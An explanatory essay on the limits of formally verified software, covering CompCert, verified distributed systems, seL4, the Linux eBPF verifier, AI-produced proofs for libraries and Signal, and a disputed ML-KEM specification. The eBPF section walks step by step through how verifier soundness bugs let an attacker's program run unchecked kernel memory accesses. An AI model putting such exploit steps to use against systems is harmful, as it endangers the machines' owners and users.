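Tests in 2011 found faults in unverified parts of the CompCert compiler. CompCert translates C programs into processor instructions, and its central theorem is that the translated program behaves as the source program does. At the time, the theorem did not cover the front end, which reads the source text and prepares it for the verified stages.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs whose results the language fully determines. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently miscompiled others.

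CompCert's mistranslations came from its unverified front end. Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's formal description of PowerPC processors. One PowerPC instruction stores a number in a 16-bit field, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The description left out this limit, so the verified stages could produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit. The assembler, which converts instructions to binary code, rejected them, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

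After CompCert's developers fixed the front end, Yang and colleagues tested the newest version for about six years of processor time and found no further mistranslation. They found bugs in the optimising stages of all the other compilers they tested, but none in CompCert's. This is stronger evidence for verification than the lean-zip experiment, because unverified compilers failed the same test. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than its main rivals and so has fewer opportunities for error.

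*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Such a port still needs a correct description of each processor, and if the original description omits one of a processor's limits, an agent could copy the omission.

### Distributed systems and the seL4 kernel

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems that each coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

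None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols. Most were in a thin layer of unverified code that connects each protocol to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that a message would not arrive twice, but real networks sometimes deliver duplicates, which could make its stored data inconsistent. Other bugs were in specifications and verification tools. For instance, IronFleet's build tool could treat a solver crash as a successful proof.

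Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit to test the boundaries between verified and unverified parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. This suggests that a list of a proof's assumptions is a good guide to where testers should look.

SeL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that isolates other programs from one another. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does what its specification requires. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in that code, and the proof exposed another 144. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the verification effort at about twenty person-years.

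The 2009 proof assumed that the following were correct:

- the C compiler
- the kernel's hand-written assembly code
- the code that starts the kernel
- the hardware, including the way the kernel manages the processor's caches

Later work compared the compiled kernel with the C code, so for some processors the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. The hardware assumption can't be removed this way. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many processors infer the contents of the kernel's memory from how long certain operations took. The seL4 proof contained no mistake, but its hardware model did not include this behaviour, and seL4's developers had to add a defence for affected processors.

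### How the Linux verifier tracks values

The Linux kernel has used an automatic verifier on other people's code since 2014. The code is in eBPF, a simple instruction set for small programs that run inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so one that writes to the wrong address can give its author control of the whole machine.

The program's author supplies no proof. The verifier follows the possible paths through the code and records which values each register (a slot that holds one number) might contain. It approximates these values in two ways, as a range and as a bit pattern in which each bit is 0, 1 or unknown.

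Suppose a program reads a byte x from the network and uses it as an index into an 8-element array. The verifier records that x lies between 0 and 255 and rejects the program. If the program first exits whenever x is greater than 7, x lies between 0 and 7 on the remaining path, and the verifier accepts the program. The programmer could instead keep only the lowest three bits of x. The verifier would then record that all the higher bits are 0, so x is at most 7.

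These rules have to be sound for every instruction, and several were not. In 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported a bug in how the verifier handled an instruction that puts a 32-bit number into a 64-bit register. When the number consisted of 32 ones, the processor filled the other half of the register with zeros, giving 4,294,967,295. The verifier's rule filled that half with ones instead, giving −1. If an attacker's program compared the register with −1, the verifier treated the two as always equal and didn't check the code that would run if they differed. They differed at run time, so that code ran unchecked.

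A bug that Manfred Paul exploited in 2020 has the same cause as the false certificate for 8-bit division, but with larger numbers. The faulty rule took the range of a 64-bit number and worked out the range of its lower 32 bits from the two ends alone. An attack could proceed as follows:

1. The program checks that x lies between 1 and 2^32 + 1.
2. The lower 32 bits of both ends equal 1, so the verifier concludes that the lower half of x is always 1.
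3. The attacker supplies x = 2, which is within the range but has a lower half of 2.
4. The program extracts the second-lowest bit of x. The verifier records it as 0, but it is really 1.
5. The program multiplies this bit by a million and adds the result to an array position. The verifier records an increase of 0, but the program moves a million places past the intended element.

Paul used the bug to take over a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Kernel developers removed the faulty rule and later wrote new code to track the lower 32 bits separately. The new code's rules for bitwise operations contained another soundness bug, which Paul reported in 2021.

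### Attempts to verify the Linux verifier

Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, built a tool that translates the kernel's C code for the range rules into logical formulas. An SMT solver looks for a value that an eBPF instruction can produce but the verifier's range excludes. If a rule is unsound, the tool tries to generate an eBPF program that demonstrates the error. They checked 16 kernel versions from Linux 4.14 to 5.19, found new bugs in older versions and proved the range analysis in the newest one sound.

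The proof does not cover the rest of the verifier. For example, the verifier saves time by skipping a path if it has already checked one that it treats as at least as general. In 2023, Google researchers used a fuzzer called Buzzer to find a bug in this step, not in the range rules, that let unsafe programs through.

After the verifier accepts a program, a compiler in the kernel translates it to machine code, and an error in that compiler can make the program unsafe. In *Specification and Verification in the Field* (2020), Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues developed a method for verifying these compilers and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five of them.

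Major Linux distributions now prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default, partly because of soundness bugs in the verifier and partly because processor flaws let attackers misuse programs that the verifier had correctly accepted. With this restriction, the verifier mostly protects the kernel against mistakes by privileged users rather than against unprivileged attackers.

*Keel* (2026) proposes bringing proof-carrying code to eBPF, with a verified proof checker inside the kernel. In such a design, the program's author finds the proof, so the kernel needs only rules for checking it. Those rules would still need an accurate description of what each instruction does, and a mistake in such a description caused Horn's bug.

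### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used AI to verify existing libraries instead of writing new ones. Their project, OSS-Verify, covers 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Lim and colleagues describe how it works.

The specification comes from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers had already written to pass random data to their libraries. For each harness, OSS-Verify proceeds as follows:

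1. It compiles the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds detectors that turn invalid memory access and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A script combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the claim that the program never crashes.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof, which the kernel of Rocq checks. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long.
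4. If the agent finds a real bug, it changes the library and proves the claim for the new version. To discourage agents from deleting useful behaviour, the system penalises changes and records each one for people to audit.

A finished certificate means that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion, for every operating system response and memory layout that the model allows. Some harnesses also check that decompression recovers the original data, and their certificates cover that too. The model covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code.

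The project found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine reports that one, in an image decoder, needed about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, conditions a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. Another was a logical error that let someone bypass a limit on loading files.

The certified program usually differs from the one people use. Most users run a library compiled for Intel, AMD or Arm processors, without the detectors and as part of a larger application. Correcting the source code benefits them too, but only after they install the corrected version, and the theorem still covers only the RISC-V program.

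### Calls that a harness never makes

Lim and colleagues object that a harness makes a fixed series of calls, while other programs may use a library differently. They illustrate this with a small library they wrote, which opens a block of data, reads part of it into a buffer and closes it. The harness reads only once, and its certificate is correct. But if a program opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end, because only 24 bytes remain.

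They then studied 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, 22.1 per cent of the functions that a library offers to other programs appeared by name in its harness. The share was 58.0 per cent for zlib and 6.5 per cent for cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data. These figures probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because one function that reads a file may call most of the library internally. They also don't show whether the other functions contain bugs.

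As a replacement, Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls. An AI system writes each harness from the library's code and documentation, and people review it. These harnesses name 89.3 per cent of the functions on average. The researchers say testing with them exposed new bugs, but don't say how many. They have published the harnesses as challenges for others to prove. This will be harder because a proof must cover call sequences of any length.

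The paper's example harness also fails to cover every legal use. Its rules allow a program to read up to 64 bytes at a time, but its code requests at most 63. It opens blocks of at most 255 bytes and never has two open at once, although the paper elsewhere counts having two open as legal. A proof about this harness would therefore leave out some legal uses, and a reader can find them only by comparing the code with the rules.

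Verifying a complete application is another way to avoid a fixed series of calls. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with proofs that its programs for RISC-V and Intel-type processors never get stuck on any input. The proofs cover the engine's built-in compiler and all the code it can generate, so users don't have to trust the C compiler that built the engine. One researcher directed AI agents for four weeks, and the proof is 75 times as long as the code. The proofs cover every input, but they don't show that the engine calculates the right answer.

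### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind's project on the messaging service Signal aimed to prove more than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* on 10 November that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal's code.

The agents worked on libsignal, the encryption library in Signal's apps, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions, memory and system calls behave. About 1.2 million lines of Lean then prove that the protocol is secure, and 5.3 million lines prove that the compiled program follows it. DeepMind's announcement gives a total of only "over three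 million lines", so the counts may include different things.

Libnanews' *Signal* describes the scope of the result. It covers two parts of the protocol:

- PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even when one of them is offline.
- The Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation, to limit the damage if someone steals one.

The theorems cover message secrecy, the identity of the people exchanging messages, and protection before and after certain key thefts. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof. The proof uses contracts in place of the low-level cryptographic code and assumes that the code satisfies them. PQXDH is designed to resist quantum computers, but its authentication still relies on a conventional cryptographic assumption.

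The result doesn't cover Signal's apps, the phones they run on, or an attacker who keeps access to someone's phone. Tom's Hardware describes the library as proved to work exactly as advertised, which is too broad given the contracts. The article is right that the proof would not detect an altered app that copied messages before encrypting them.

DeepMind also tested whether its specifications could reject faulty code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the researchers restored two bugs that Signal had fixed, and the agents proved each faulty version insecure. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failure to prove security. But the researchers already understood both bugs when they chose them, and two successes don't show how many other faults the specifications would catch.

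The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The work took four weeks, but the report says Signal's earlier verification made it faster, so a library that nobody has studied before may take longer. DeepMind did not disclose what it spent. Its researchers put most of their effort into specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification.

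### Specifications that may not match the code

The low-level cryptographic code that DeepMind replaced with contracts may have its own certificates. One widely used library of such code, libcrux, includes an implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. In the OpenSSL Conference presentation *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, the library's makers call this code formally verified and say that Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal use it.

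Symbolic Software (2026) alleges that libcrux's formal specification of ML-KEM has described a different function from the official standard since August 2024. If the code followed the standard, trying to prove that it matched the specification should have exposed the difference. But the project's build settings made the verifier accept that part without proof, while a status page listed it as fully verified. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, and Cryspen has published a response.

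If the code follows the standard and only the specification differs, messages are as secure as before, but users can't treat the certificate as evidence of that. If Signal's library relies on this part of libcrux, one of the assumptions behind DeepMind's proof is also in dispute.

Anthropic is more open about a similar gap in FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that its developers don't promise that all three agree. They proved the protocol sound in Lean and provide a slow reference verifier there. The faster C++ verifier gave the same answer on every test proof, but those tests don't cover every proof someone might submit.

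### Causes and rates

The faults had several different causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Examples | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Code without a theorem | Lean-zip's archive reader, CompCert's front end, network code in distributed systems | List the unverified parts and fuzz them |
| Error in the trusted base | Lean's memory allocation, IronFleet's response to a solver crash | Test the compiled program and make the tools fail on purpose |
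| Model that omits real behaviour | PowerPC's 16-bit limit, duplicate messages in Chapar, Meltdown | Compare the model with real machines and networks |
| Unsound rule in an automatic verifier | Linux's range rules | Prove the rules sound |
| Wrong or narrow specification | Lim and colleagues' constructed library, the alleged ML-KEM error | Try examples and uses that the specification's author did not choose |
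| Missing proof | The alleged omission in libcrux | Have the build list every statement it accepted without proof |

Some faults belong in more than one row. Horn's bug was both an unsound rule and a wrong description of an instruction. The runtime error in lean-zip did damage only because the unverified archive reader passed on an impossible size.

No program in these cases violated its theorem while all the theorem's assumptions held. That can't happen if the proof checker is sound, so the absence of such cases is evidence about the checkers rather than about the quality of the software. The evidence is weak, because Lean's kernel had soundness bugs in 2026 that nobody had noticed through ordinary use.

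The number of examples in each row does not reliably show how common a cause is. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the assumptions that proofs rely on, and most of the bugs they found were there. The Linux verifier attracts attackers because a single bug in it can give them control of a machine. A wrong specification rarely causes a crash, so fuzzers are likely to miss it.

These reports also don't show how often certified software fails. They describe sixteen bugs in three systems, but nobody knows how many bugs remain or what the same search would have found in similar systems without proofs. People also write about failures in verified programs more often than about verified programs that hold up. The hundreds of bugs that OSS-Verify found show that years of fuzzing had missed a great deal, but those bugs were in the libraries before verification. Estimating how many serious bugs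 remain would require a record of what users and attackers find in the corrected versions.

To compare verified and unverified software fairly, researchers would have to choose programs that do the same job, make that choice before looking for faults, test the programs equally hard, and publish every result, including tests that found no faults. The Csmith study, now fifteen years old, came closest to doing this.
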